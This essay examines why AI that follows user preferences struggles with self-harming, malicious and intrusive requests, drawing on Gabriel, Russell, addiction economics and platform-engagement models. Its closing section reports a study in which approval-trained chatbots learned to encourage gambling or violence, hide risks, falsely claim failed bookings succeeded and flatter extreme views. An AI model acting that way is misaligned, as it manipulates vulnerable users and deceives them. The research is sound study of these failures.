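# Harmful and Intrusive User Preferences as a Problem for AI That Follows Preferences

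## What it means for an AI to follow preferences

A preference-following AI is a system whose objective is to satisfy the preferences of one or more people, either as they state them or as the system infers them from their behaviour. Much of the research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions or values, draws on this idea. Its appeal is that designers don't have to decide what a good life is and build the answer into the system.

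Three requests to an AI assistant illustrate the problem. A gambler who has lost this month's rent asks for a site that will let him keep betting. A man asks for a plan to humiliate his ex-partner in front of her colleagues. A parent asks the assistant to read an adult son's posts and judge whether he is gay. All three users know what they want and say it clearly enough for a capable assistant to understand. If the assistant's purpose is to satisfy preferences, it seems that it should fulfill all three requests.

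### Six things an assistant might follow

Whether it has those jobs depends on what "following" a person means. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) set out six possible targets. Großmann (2026) still uses a shortened version of the list to map the field in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. Gabriel's definitions are as follows, illustrated with the gambler's request.

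| Target | The assistant does | With the gambler, it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what he literally tells it to do | finds a betting site, any betting site |
| Expressed intentions | what he means by the instruction | finds one that will accept him tonight |
| Revealed preferences | what his behaviour suggests he prefers | sees that he bets most nights and offers the next bet unasked |
| Informed preferences | what he would want if he were rational and knew the facts | works from the wishes he would have after a clear look at the odds and his losses |
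| Interests | what is best for him, objectively speaking | declines, and perhaps suggests where he can get help |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines this | acts on whatever that individual or society believes about gambling |

An AI that follows instructions literally can produce results the person didn't want. King Midas got exactly what he asked for. Gabriel gives the modern example of an AI that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners and went round in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race. An AI can avoid this problem by following the intention behind the words, but the intention can itself be harmful. An assistant that understands exactly what the man means by "humiliate" is more dangerous than one that takes him literally.

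Revealed preferences are the preferences an observer infers from people's choices. They are practical to use because a machine can observe choices and act on them without waiting for orders, and welfare economists have studied the method at length. But Gabriel sees no clear reason why a person's choices should settle what a machine ought to do, and he raises three objections.

People want things that harm them. They may not know about the harm, may be addicted, may heavily discount the future, or may want to hurt themselves. People also have preferences about what others do. Gabriel mentions preferences about other people's sexuality and private behaviour, as well as the malicious wish to see someone fail painfully. An AI that automatically counts such preferences can restrict the freedom or reduce the happiness of people who never asked it for anything.

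Gabriel's remaining objection, which he takes from the economist Amartya Sen, is that preferences adapt. People who have lived with deprivation may want less because they have come to believe they cannot hope for more. Gabriel concludes that a machine working from such preferences could act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination.

One natural fix is for the AI to follow informed preferences, the ones people would have if they had full information and reasoned well about means. This would help a gambler who believes that a losing streak makes a win more likely, since he may no longer want to bet once that false belief is corrected. But someone must then filter what the AI observes to correct for such errors, so the AI no longer simply follows people. David Hume also held that full information and good reasoning about means are compatible with any end, including harm to oneself or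 others. A man who wants to hurt his ex-partner may know exactly how the ex-partner will suffer and use that knowledge to plan better. Some philosophers answer that reason judges ends as well, so that a life spent counting blades of grass would be irrational however well informed the person was. Gabriel thinks this view is too contested and too vague to build on.

An AI that follows preferences also has to choose which ones to follow, because a person's preferences can conflict. A gambler may want to bet tonight and also want to keep his flat. *Constructive Alignment*, a 2026 paper on how preferences form during conversations with AI, treats preferences as layered across time horizons and levels of abstraction, but finds no obvious answer about which layer an AI should follow.

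Following people's interests instead of their preferences better addresses both of Gabriel's main worries. An assistant that looks after a person's real interests will not help him ruin himself, and one that looks after everybody's is less likely to hurt third parties. But theft may be in somebody's interest, and that does not entitle them to steal. The parent may well have an interest in knowing about the son, who has an interest in keeping it private, and a list of interests does not settle which matters more. Gabriel therefore settles on values, specifically principles that let the user direct the assistant within fixed limits. His example is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people may act as they wish unless they harm someone else. In later work with Geoff Keeling, Gabriel argues that a fair process should pick the principles. Großmann finds this more plausible than a single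 correct set of values, but objects that it only moves the problem to defining a fair process.

### How preferences get into a machine

Gabriel's list describes aims. What a given system actually follows depends on how it learned, and there are three main routes.

Developers usually rely on ratings to train language models to follow preferences. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any new answer by how likely raters would be to prefer it. They then train the original model further until its answers score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces it to the economic theory of revealed preference, which infers what people prefer from what they buy, much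 as RLHF infers it from the answers raters choose.

The preferences learned this way are mostly those of raters, who don't know the gambler. Raters also judge answers by set criteria. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) names helpfulness and harmlessness as typical ones, so a method that supposedly just follows preferences already applies a standard that no user chose. The paper also lists two weaknesses of the method. Raters can be fooled into approving an unhelpful answer, which rewards deception, and scoring one answer at a time discourages the model from asking what the user actually wants.

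*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes written rubrics and comparisons between answers as the dominant training signals in fields where no automatic check can tell a right answer from a wrong one. For the parent's request, a developer can write "does not guess at a named person's sexuality" into a rubric. With comparisons alone, the model learns that limit only if raters happen to see answers that make such guesses and mark them down.

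The second route is to infer goals from behaviour, as people often do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives an example in the interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*. You see someone doing something odd at a cash machine and suppose they want more money than one transaction allows. Then you notice a camera filming them and realise they are acting in a film. Inverse reinforcement learning automates this kind of guess. Given what a person did, it searches for a reward function (a rule that assigns a number to each outcome) under which the behaviour makes sense.

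Since nobody behaves perfectly sensibly, researchers usually add some noise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the most common formula, Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice c, E[U(c)] is the utility they can expect from it, and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and the larger β is, the closer they come to always choosing the best option. If β is 1 and someone chooses coffee over tea nine times in ten, the odds are nine to one, so the utility of coffee exceeds that of tea by the natural logarithm of nine, about 2.2. Researchers use the same formula for ratings, where the options are two answers. The calculation is also the same when the options are "bet" and "go home", and the formula has no term for whether betting is good for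 the person.

Inferring preferences from behaviour is unreliable even when the preferences are harmless. Russell (2022) points out in *If We Succeed* that a machine that assumes perfect rationality could watch a chess player blunder and conclude that the player wanted to lose. Any given behaviour can also be explained by many reward functions, a problem that Gabriel discusses under the name of degeneracy. The extreme case, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take from earlier work by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, is a person who always acts to frustrate their own preferences. Observing someone's behaviour cannot rule out this interpretation, even if we favour simple explanations.

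The third route, the assistance game, explicitly models the assistant's uncertainty about the human's goal. A human and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the assistant, and θ represents the goal. Both try to maximize the expected total of R over time, but at the start only the human knows θ. The assistant starts with a probability distribution over possible goals and updates it as it watches the human, so it has a reason to ask, to wait and to accept correction. It gains nothing by fooling the human, because its success depends on the true goal rather than on anyone's rating.

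For years researchers could play such games only with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues used a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals, each of them a house that the human could see and the assistant could not. A simulated human working alone finished about 71 per cent of the house, placing or removing blocks about 200 times. When the trained assistant helped, the pair finished about 80 per cent, with the human placing or removing blocks 158 times and the assistant building 27 per cent of the house. In one episode with a real person, the assistant built the walls too high, but after the person broke a single block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. Human participants rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human helper. These results are good evidence that a machine can learn what someone wants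 by watching, but not evidence about the three requests, because every goal in the experiment was a house and none was something an assistant should refuse to build.

### Russell's three principles

Russell, whose group developed assistance games, has given the most explicit case for preference-following AI. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes three principles, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

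1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell counts inaction, commands, requests, permissions, and even artifacts and social structures as "behaviour", so an instruction is just one more piece of evidence about what a person prefers. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he explained that "fetch the coffee" is a small local sign of a much larger preference structure, which also includes not killing anyone for the coffee and not emptying one's bank account. This helps with the gambler, because an AI can consider the request for a betting site alongside other evidence, such as the need to pay rent.

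Russell argues that a machine can predict a preference without having it. This is his answer to critics, who tend to ask whether a machine that learns from people will pick up their vices. In an essay for Edge, he describes a household robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning. The robot learns that the owner values coffee in some circumstances, but it doesn't start wanting coffee itself. His talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (Russell, 2017) applies this distinction to bad conduct. People who raid the fridge at night need not fear that their robot will do the same. It will understand the motive and may, "if appropriate", help them resist. If a passport official takes bribes to feed his family and send his children to school, the robot will learn this and help him send his children to school, without taking bribes itself.

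A robot that does not desire coffee still makes it, because its only objective is to satisfy its owner's preferences. The same reasoning applies when a man wants to humiliate his ex-partner. In a two-player assistance game, he and his AI assistant share a reward function, R, so if his reward rises with her humiliation, the assistant's does too. The assistant therefore works towards her humiliation, even though it bears her no ill will.

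The bribery example avoids this problem only because the official's bad conduct is a means to a decent end, which the robot can serve in another way. The man wants humiliation itself, so his request has no decent end for the robot to serve instead. In the fridge example, applying "if appropriate" requires a judgement about which wishes a person is better off resisting, and the three principles don't provide one.

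Uncertainty doesn't protect anyone for long either. A machine unsure whether the man means it will check with him, and he will confirm. Russell said in answer to a question after his talk that the machine becomes more certain as it becomes more correct, which is desirable for a harmless request like coffee. The alignment researcher Alex Turner, discussing the book on his site TurnTrout, worries that once a machine has fully learned its target, it has no further reason to defer to people and pursues the target directly. If the target is malicious, the machine is safest while it is still uncertain.

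Russell also replies that his machine serves everybody. It must respect the ex-partner's preferences along with the man's, and in most cases her wish not to suffer should outweigh his wish that she does. This answers many cases of malice, but the machine still counts his spite as a reason to harm her, and the principles don't specify how much weight that reason should get. Russell recognises this problem. He lists "the preferences of evil individuals" among the open problems in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, and in his book he models ill will with a number called the caring factor, which measures how much one person's utility rises or falls with another's well-being.

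He has also appealed to a right as a limit on preferences. Replying to an essay by the magazine editor Nathan Gardels, he said that if someone's deeply held religious belief requires killing you, your right to life trumps the belief "every time". Gardels prints the exchange in *Human-Compatible AI*. Most people would agree, but a right that always takes precedence can't come from adding up preferences, because enough believers could change the total. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace this gap to expected utility theory, which covers how an agent should pursue its preferences but not which preferences are acceptable. This is part of why they would align assistants with the norms of their role instead.

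### Self-harming, malicious and intrusive preferences

The gambler has a self-harming preference, meaning that satisfying it makes him worse off. Because the person asking is also the person harmed, an assistant can look for grounds to refuse in what he would want if he reasoned well, or in a second-order desire, such as a wish not to want to gamble. This risks paternalism. A person with money to spare who enjoys a weekly bet may not have a self-harming preference, and an assistant that treats him as an addict replaces his judgment of what is good for him with its own guess.

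Looking for the user's deeper preferences is little help in the ex-partner case. A malicious preference is a wish, held for its own sake, that another person fare worse, and the man may endorse his on calm reflection. Since the loss falls on someone else, the question is how much weight his wish should get against hers, if any. One proposal is a preference filter, a rule that gives certain preferences no weight before the rest are added up. The filter has to separate malice from ordinary rivalry. A job applicant who hopes the other candidate interviews badly wants the job, and would be just as happy if the other candidate found a better job elsewhere.

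The parent's preference is intrusive because it concerns how another person conducts a private matter such as religion or sexuality. It need not be malicious. The parent may love the son and worry about him, in which case filtering out ill will would not remove the preference. Adding everyone's preferences together is no safer. If both parents, the grandparents and half the congregation want to know, their combined preferences may outweigh that of one man who would rather they didn't. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin used the term "external preference" for any preference about what other people get or do. The term covers malicious and generous preferences as well as this one, so it cannot by itself identify which preferences to exclude. The son needs a rule that some matters are his to disclose, however many people want to know and however kindly they ask.

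One request can involve more than one of these preferences. The man who wants revenge may also be ruining his own life over it. The parent may want to welcome the child or lock the child out, and the assistant will often see the same question in both cases.

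## Why an addicted user's choices mislead a machine that learns from them

Suppose a machine records the gambler's choices for 30 evenings, and he bets on 27 of them. The estimate from the Boltzmann formula is that he values betting well above going home. On the other three evenings, he had left his bank card with his sister so that he couldn't bet. The formula counts those evenings as random errors, although they may be the machine's best evidence of what he wants.

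Whether the machine has gone wrong depends on what addiction is. Some economists have argued that an addicted gambler's bets are a reliable guide to his preferences, and others that many of those bets are mistakes.

### Two economic accounts of addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that addicts have stable preferences and plan ahead to satisfy them. In their model, past use of an addictive good leaves behind a stock, S, which they call consumption capital. The stock grows with current use, c, and fades at a rate δ:

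dS/dt = c − δS

A larger stock makes the next dose more attractive. If the good is harmful, a larger stock also lowers the user's well-being and earnings. A rational user adds the cost of this future damage to the market price of each dose, and Becker and Murphy call the sum the full price. A person is addicted when using more now leads him to use more later. That happens when a larger stock raises the appeal of the next dose by more than it raises the full price.

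The model explains some behaviour that looks irrational. In a strong addiction, either heavy use or abstinence today makes sense if the person will continue the same way. Cutting down halfway is a poor plan, so people who quit do it abruptly. Becker and Murphy compare addicts who say they want to stop but can't to single people who say they want to marry but are unable to. Such people will act once they find a way to make the long-term benefit exceed the short-term loss. The theory allows for unhappy addicts, since people often become addicted after a death, a divorce or some other blow, but it implies that they "would be even more unhappy" if somebody stopped them.

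If this theory is right, the machine has inferred the gambler's preferences correctly. He has already weighed the rent against the bet, and the theory sets no limit on how heavily he may discount next month. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* explains that, under this theory, governments should regulate addictive goods only because of the harm that users do to others. An assistant following the same rule would have no reason to refuse the gambler for his own sake.

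The theory predicts that users cut down as soon as they learn of a future price rise. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* describes the earlier evidence for this as fragile and reports a new test, based on cigarette taxes that American states had enacted but not yet begun to collect. Smokers did cut down in advance. But this doesn't show that they were in control of their smoking, because someone can buy fewer packs because a tax is coming and still smoke after resolving not to.

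Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, assume that an addict's use is often a mistake. They also assume that experience with a drug makes people sensitive to cues that trigger mistaken use, and that addicts know they are sensitive to these cues and try to manage it.

The premise about mistakes rests on brain research that Bernheim and Rangel (2005) summarise for general readers in *From neuroscience to public policy*. The brain has a fast system that learns to forecast near-term pleasure. In experiments, often with monkeys, dopamine activity at first followed a reward. With training, it shifted to the cue that signalled the reward, and it grew with the size of the reward the animal had learned to expect. Addictive drugs set off dopamine directly, so the system learns to forecast far more pleasure than the drug delivers. Craving can therefore grow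 even when enjoyment does not. Rats injected with amphetamine in part of this system wanted rewards more but showed no sign of liking them more.

In Bernheim and Rangel's model, a person is in one of two modes. In the cold mode he chooses what he most prefers, while in the hot mode he uses the drug whatever he prefers. The chance of entering the hot mode rises with past use and depends on where he goes and what he happens to come across. He may also choose the drug in the cold mode, so use is sometimes a mistake and sometimes rational. A machine would have to identify which mode produced a choice before working out how much the choice reveals about his preferences.

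Applied to the gambler, the theories give different readings of the same events:

| What the machine sees | If Becker and Murphy are right | If Bernheim and Rangel are right |
|---|---|---|
| He bets most nights | Betting is worth the cost to him | Some bets reflect what he wants and others follow a cue |
| He says he wants to stop | He will stop when quitting costs him less | He may mean it and still fail |
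| He bets after passing his old betting shop | A bet was worth more to him that evening | The shop triggered a bet he may not have wanted |
| He leaves his bank card with his sister | He is trying out a way to make quitting easier | He expects a craving and wants to be unable to act on it |

Even a well-documented case may not show which of two explanations of addiction is right. Most American soldiers who became addicted to drugs in Vietnam gave them up after coming home. Becker and Murphy attribute such addictions to extraordinary stress, which ended when the soldiers left Vietnam. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that the veterans encountered fewer of the cues they associated with the drug.

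The bank card is the hardest case for Becker and Murphy, because a person who always picks his best option can't gain from having fewer options. Yet addicts check into locked clinics, and some drinkers take disulfiram, a drug that makes alcohol physically unpleasant. Becker and Murphy can describe a smoking clinic as part of a search for a less painful way to quit. A locked door is harder to explain this way, because it helps only someone who expects to try to leave.

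The record of attempts to quit also fits Bernheim and Rangel's account better. In 2000, 70 per cent of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41 per cent tried to quit and stopped for at least a day, but only 4.7 per cent stopped for more than three months. Relapse often comes after withdrawal is over, which is hard to explain if addicts plan rationally, since the hardest part of quitting is behind them. Most of this evidence concerns drugs, though, and Bernheim and Rangel mention a continuing debate over whether activities such as shopping or internet use can be addictive in the clinical sense.

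### A platform that means well

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a model of an online platform to show that a machine can make the same kind of error with no drug involved and no bad motive. The paper begins with a party guest who nearly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. The platform is in the host's position because it is meant only to benefit the user but can observe only how long the user stays.

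The user scrolls through a stream of items, and two parts of the mind respond to each one. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 is reflective and looks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones, which is a contestable choice. Their model needs four numbers:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
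- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next item whatever system 2 wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the "moreishness" of the content.
- 1 is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time that one item takes.

A session has two parts. In the first, system 2 is interested. This part lasts 1/(1−q) items on average, which is five items if q is 0.8, and each item brings a net gain of v − 1. Then system 2 has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. The second part lasts p/(1−p) items on average. Each of those items is worth nothing to system 2 and costs 1 in lost time. Adding the two parts gives:

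Expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

Expected welfare = (v−1)/(1−q) − p/(1−p)

System 2 foresees all this. If expected welfare is negative, the user doesn't open the app at all.

Say that v is 1.5 and q is 0.8, and that the platform changes its content in a way that raises only p:

| p | Average session | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 items | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 items | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 items | 0.17 |
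| 0.75 | none, because the user has quit | 0 (a visit would bring −0.5) |

The platform sees only session lengths and takes longer sessions as a sign of happier users, which would be a reasonable guess if p were always zero. Each increase in p from 0 to 0.7 therefore looks like an improvement, although by 0.7 the user has lost nearly all the benefit of visiting. At about 0.71, sessions reach their maximum of 7.5 items and welfare falls to zero. Beyond that point, the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that if only moreishness varies, the content that keeps people longest leaves them no better off than if they had stayed away.

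A higher p can sometimes leave the user better off, because content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection. If v rises along with p in the example, so that v = 1.5 + p, welfare climbs from 2.5 to a peak of about 4 when p is near 0.55, then falls to zero near 0.87. Sessions keep getting longer as p rises, so the platform can't tell from their length where welfare peaks.

Longer sessions may not mean that a user is better off, even when system 1 plays no part. Someone may watch a long series of instructional videos and learn no more than they would have from one short video. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising session length is nearly as good as maximising welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. A platform that measures only session length can't check whether either condition holds.

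Collecting more of the same data doesn't help the platform learn which users it is serving well. Suppose two users, Anna and Ben, both get an average value of 4 from an item while they are interested. For Anna, q is 0.8 and p is 0.5, and for Ben the two numbers are swapped. Both users' sessions average six items, and in this model the whole spread of short and long sessions is also the same. Yet a session is worth 14 to Anna and only 2 to Ben, because on average Anna wants about five items and sees one more, while Ben wants about two and scrolls through another four.

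The model leaves out some of what makes addiction serious. In it, using the platform doesn't change the user, whereas in Becker and Murphy's model each dose makes the next more attractive. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that moreishness is only part of addiction. They also assume that people accurately forecast their own weakness. Someone who underestimates p may keep using the platform after it stops being worthwhile, so the platform doesn't even get the warning that quitting would have given. Training a language model on users' ratings creates a similar problem if people rate highly what they later regret.

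### Why more observation doesn't settle the question

Session length is a crude measure, but even with a fuller record of someone's behaviour, a machine couldn't tell a strong want from weak self-control without assumptions that the record doesn't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

One approach models a person as two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the person wants. The planner, which includes every bias and lapse, turns those wants into behaviour. A machine observes only the behaviour and has to infer both parts. But any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the planner could be a rule that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants.

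A gambler may love betting and plan well. He may instead have little self-control and want above all to keep his flat. He may even detest betting and reliably choose what he likes least, a perverse case that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise. All three descriptions can fit every bet he has ever placed. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the machine already knows exactly what he would do in every possible situation, so a longer record of his bets would not settle which description is true.

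An obvious reply is that the machine should choose the simplest explanation, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Among the simplest explanations they find three useless ones:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants, at each moment, exactly what he is doing.
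- The person wants the opposite of whatever he is doing and always picks the worst option.

Sensible explanations are probably longer, because they have to specify each bias in detail. For example, the program must include both the fact that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay and the reason the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, which reverses both the wants and the planner.

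This part of the argument is less certain than the proof about planners. A program's length depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also argue that sensible explanations are complex, but present this as a conjecture.

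People regularly guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this agreement to shared assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as a lapse. They call these normative assumptions, and compare the problem to Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. Revealed preference is one such assumption. Becker and Murphy assume that the gambler consistently does what is best by his own standards, and Bernheim and Rangel assume that a cue can make him do something else. A machine has to assume one of these views, or some mixture, before it can infer anything about his welfare from his bets.

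People share only some of their assumptions about why people act as they do, so designers can't rely on shared assumptions alone. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which the order of the questions changed what people said they valued.

### Assumptions and data that help

Modest assumptions can still be useful. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) wrote a program that allows for temptation. They were worried about people who, for example, smoke every day, wish to quit and regret each cigarette. A program that treats departures from the best choice as random noise might predict such a person's smoking very well but be wrong about what the person values.

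Their program assumes that people may discount the future hyperbolically, which means dividing the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. If k is 1, someone prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, the person's preference reverses and they take the $100.

Evans and colleagues illustrate the consequences with people walking to lunch. Alice would rather eat at a vegetarian cafe and takes the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop. Once she is close to the shop, she gives in and eats there instead. Beth has similar tastes but knows she would be tempted, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The program tries many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and noise, and calculates how likely each is to produce the observed walk. Unless Alice's behaviour is just noise, she must value the cafe more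 than the doughnuts, because she headed for it, but not by enough to resist them when she was close.

In a further test, a person ate doughnuts on two days and took Beth's detour to the cafe on a third. A program that doesn't account for temptation infers that this person prefers doughnuts. The program of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe. When they showed the same three walks to 50 people, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is too close to an even split to show that most people would agree, but it does show that many people don't simply count choices. Because the walkers were invented, the program's results could be checked only against human judgments, not against a real person's preferences.

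The detour is informative because it is hard to explain as a taste for doughnuts. But the walker may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it had closed. When participants had no background information about the walker's tastes or knowledge, they cited false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. Similarly, a machine would learn more from the evenings when the gambler leaves his card behind if it knew that he hadn't forgotten it.

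In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, which Russell co-wrote, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still learning how to get what they want. They assume that the learner improves over time, either by closing the gap with the best strategy or by settling into Boltzmann behaviour. They prove that some methods can then recover the learner's preferences with guarantees, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. Improvement is a natural assumption for a beginner at chess, but it may be backwards for an addict, because on Bernheim and Rangel's account experience with a drug makes the brain's forecasts worse.

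Machines can also collect different data. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they had wanted to spend. Ben would say he wanted two items, but the platform could see that he looked at six. The four extra items mean that p/(1−p) is 4, so p is 0.8, and the platform can now tell him from Anna. The platform could also track visitor numbers, because if sessions get longer while fewer people come, the content has probably become more moreish. It could also suggest breaks, because users who leave as soon as they get a pause were probably staying on impulse.

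These measures can't simply replace session length as the target. Someone who never opens the app doesn't regret any time on it, so a platform that minimised regret would do best by driving everyone away. The measures also depend on assumptions about the mind, such as that a pause gives system 2 a chance to take over. Kleinberg and colleagues say that designers have to supply such assumptions because the data alone don't provide them.

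### How much use people would rather avoid

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song 2021, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022) estimates the amount of unwanted use. In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The paper defines addiction as a combination of habit formation, where use today increases demand tomorrow, and self-control problems, where people use more today than they would have chosen in advance. The researchers tested for each with a separate randomised treatment.

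To test for habit, they paid one group $2.50 for each hour of reduced use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. The group still used these apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

The same treatment tested Becker and Murphy's model of a forward-looking addict. Participants learned about the payments three weeks in advance. Someone who knows that use is habit-forming, and plans accordingly, should start cutting down at once to make the paid weeks easier. Participants understood the habit well enough to predict correctly that the effect would outlast the payments, but they mostly didn't act on that understanding. Their early response was only 12 per cent of what the model implied, and it may have been zero.

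To test for self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues let another randomly chosen group set daily time limits on each app. Changes took effect only the next day, and in most cases participants couldn't override a limit immediately. They therefore had to decide in advance, away from immediate temptation, which is close to what Bernheim and Rangel call the cold mode. Without being paid to, 78 per cent set limits that constrained their use, and they kept doing so until the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, or 16 per cent. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks. A machine that learned only from screen time would have treated those 22 minutes as time they wanted to spend on the apps.

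Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than the 22 minutes measured in the experiment because people who use less today want less tomorrow, so the reduction grows over time. The 48 minutes therefore depend on an economic model and its assumptions, such as how quickly a habit fades. The sample consisted of volunteers during a pandemic. The surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their own ideal use, and merely offering the tool would probably have reduced use by less. The estimate is also lower because it assumes that the tool removed self-control problems completely, and because it does not reweight the sample to resemble the American population.

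*Digital addiction*, a policy brief with the same title by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), adds that platforms have changed since 2020, especially through the growth of short videos. The figures also don't apply directly to the gambler. The main American manual of psychiatric diagnosis recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but doesn't list social media addiction. The brief also describes a landmark decision of March 2026, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, which found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, however, a platform can produce overuse without intending to.

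People can overuse a product and still be better off with it. Allcott and colleagues value the loss from self-control problems at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year across American users. Estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. Participants in the paid group reported slightly higher well-being, mainly because they could concentrate better, but their happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

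The average of 31 per cent is also a poor guide to any one person. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. About 42 per cent didn't want to change how much they used their phones. A machine that cut everyone's use by a third would take away time that some people wanted and leave others with far more than they wanted. Asking people first whether they want to cut down would help. In the original experiment, Allcott and colleagues found that both treatments did more good for participants who had said at the start that they did.

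## How training on user approval can make a model encourage harmful habits

Suppose the gambler asks a chatbot whether one more evening of betting would be so bad. The chatbot could answer that he deserves some fun after a hard week, or remind him that on Monday he said he wanted to stop. If he gives the first answer a thumbs-up and the reminder a thumbs-down, and the developer trains the model on ratings like his, the next version will be slightly more likely to tell him he deserves some fun. If he approves of that answer too, another round of training on such ratings will make it more likely still.

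Other users would prefer the reminder. A model that treats everyone alike can please only one of these groups, so training on approval favours a model that picks up clues about who will reward bad advice. It can then please both groups by encouraging the users who reward encouragement and being honest with the rest. Unlike the platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' two-system model, which could make its content more tempting, a chatbot can also argue against a user's better judgement.

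Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way. The model usually knows nothing about the rater who will score its answer, so it can learn only what works on raters in general, whereas it may know a lot about a user from earlier in the conversation or from a memory feature. Companies still have reasons to want users' ratings, which are free, help make the product popular and could help tailor answers to each person. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists these attractions and then tests what such training does to a model.

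### A chatbot trained on simulated approval

The experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with 8 billion parameters that had already been through safety training. Another model wrote about 128,000 opening situations for it, in four settings. At the start, Llama behaved well except in some cases in the advice setting.

| Setting | What the user brings | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
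|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A temptation, such as drink, gambling, theft or violence | Support for giving in | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| Advice | Doubts about doing something harmful, such as skipping medication | A pleasant experience after doing it | Leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
| Booking | A request for a ticket or table, when the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | No mention of an error | Claim that the booking went through |
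| Politics | A question that gives away the user's views | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

A language model, rather than a real person, played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. In most settings this was another copy of Llama, but the researchers used GPT-4o-mini in the advice setting because they found Llama too unrealistic there. They counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Then they trained the answering model to give more answers like those in the thumbs-up conversations and fewer like those in the thumbs-down ones. They repeated the process with new conversations from the updated model until ratings stopped rising.

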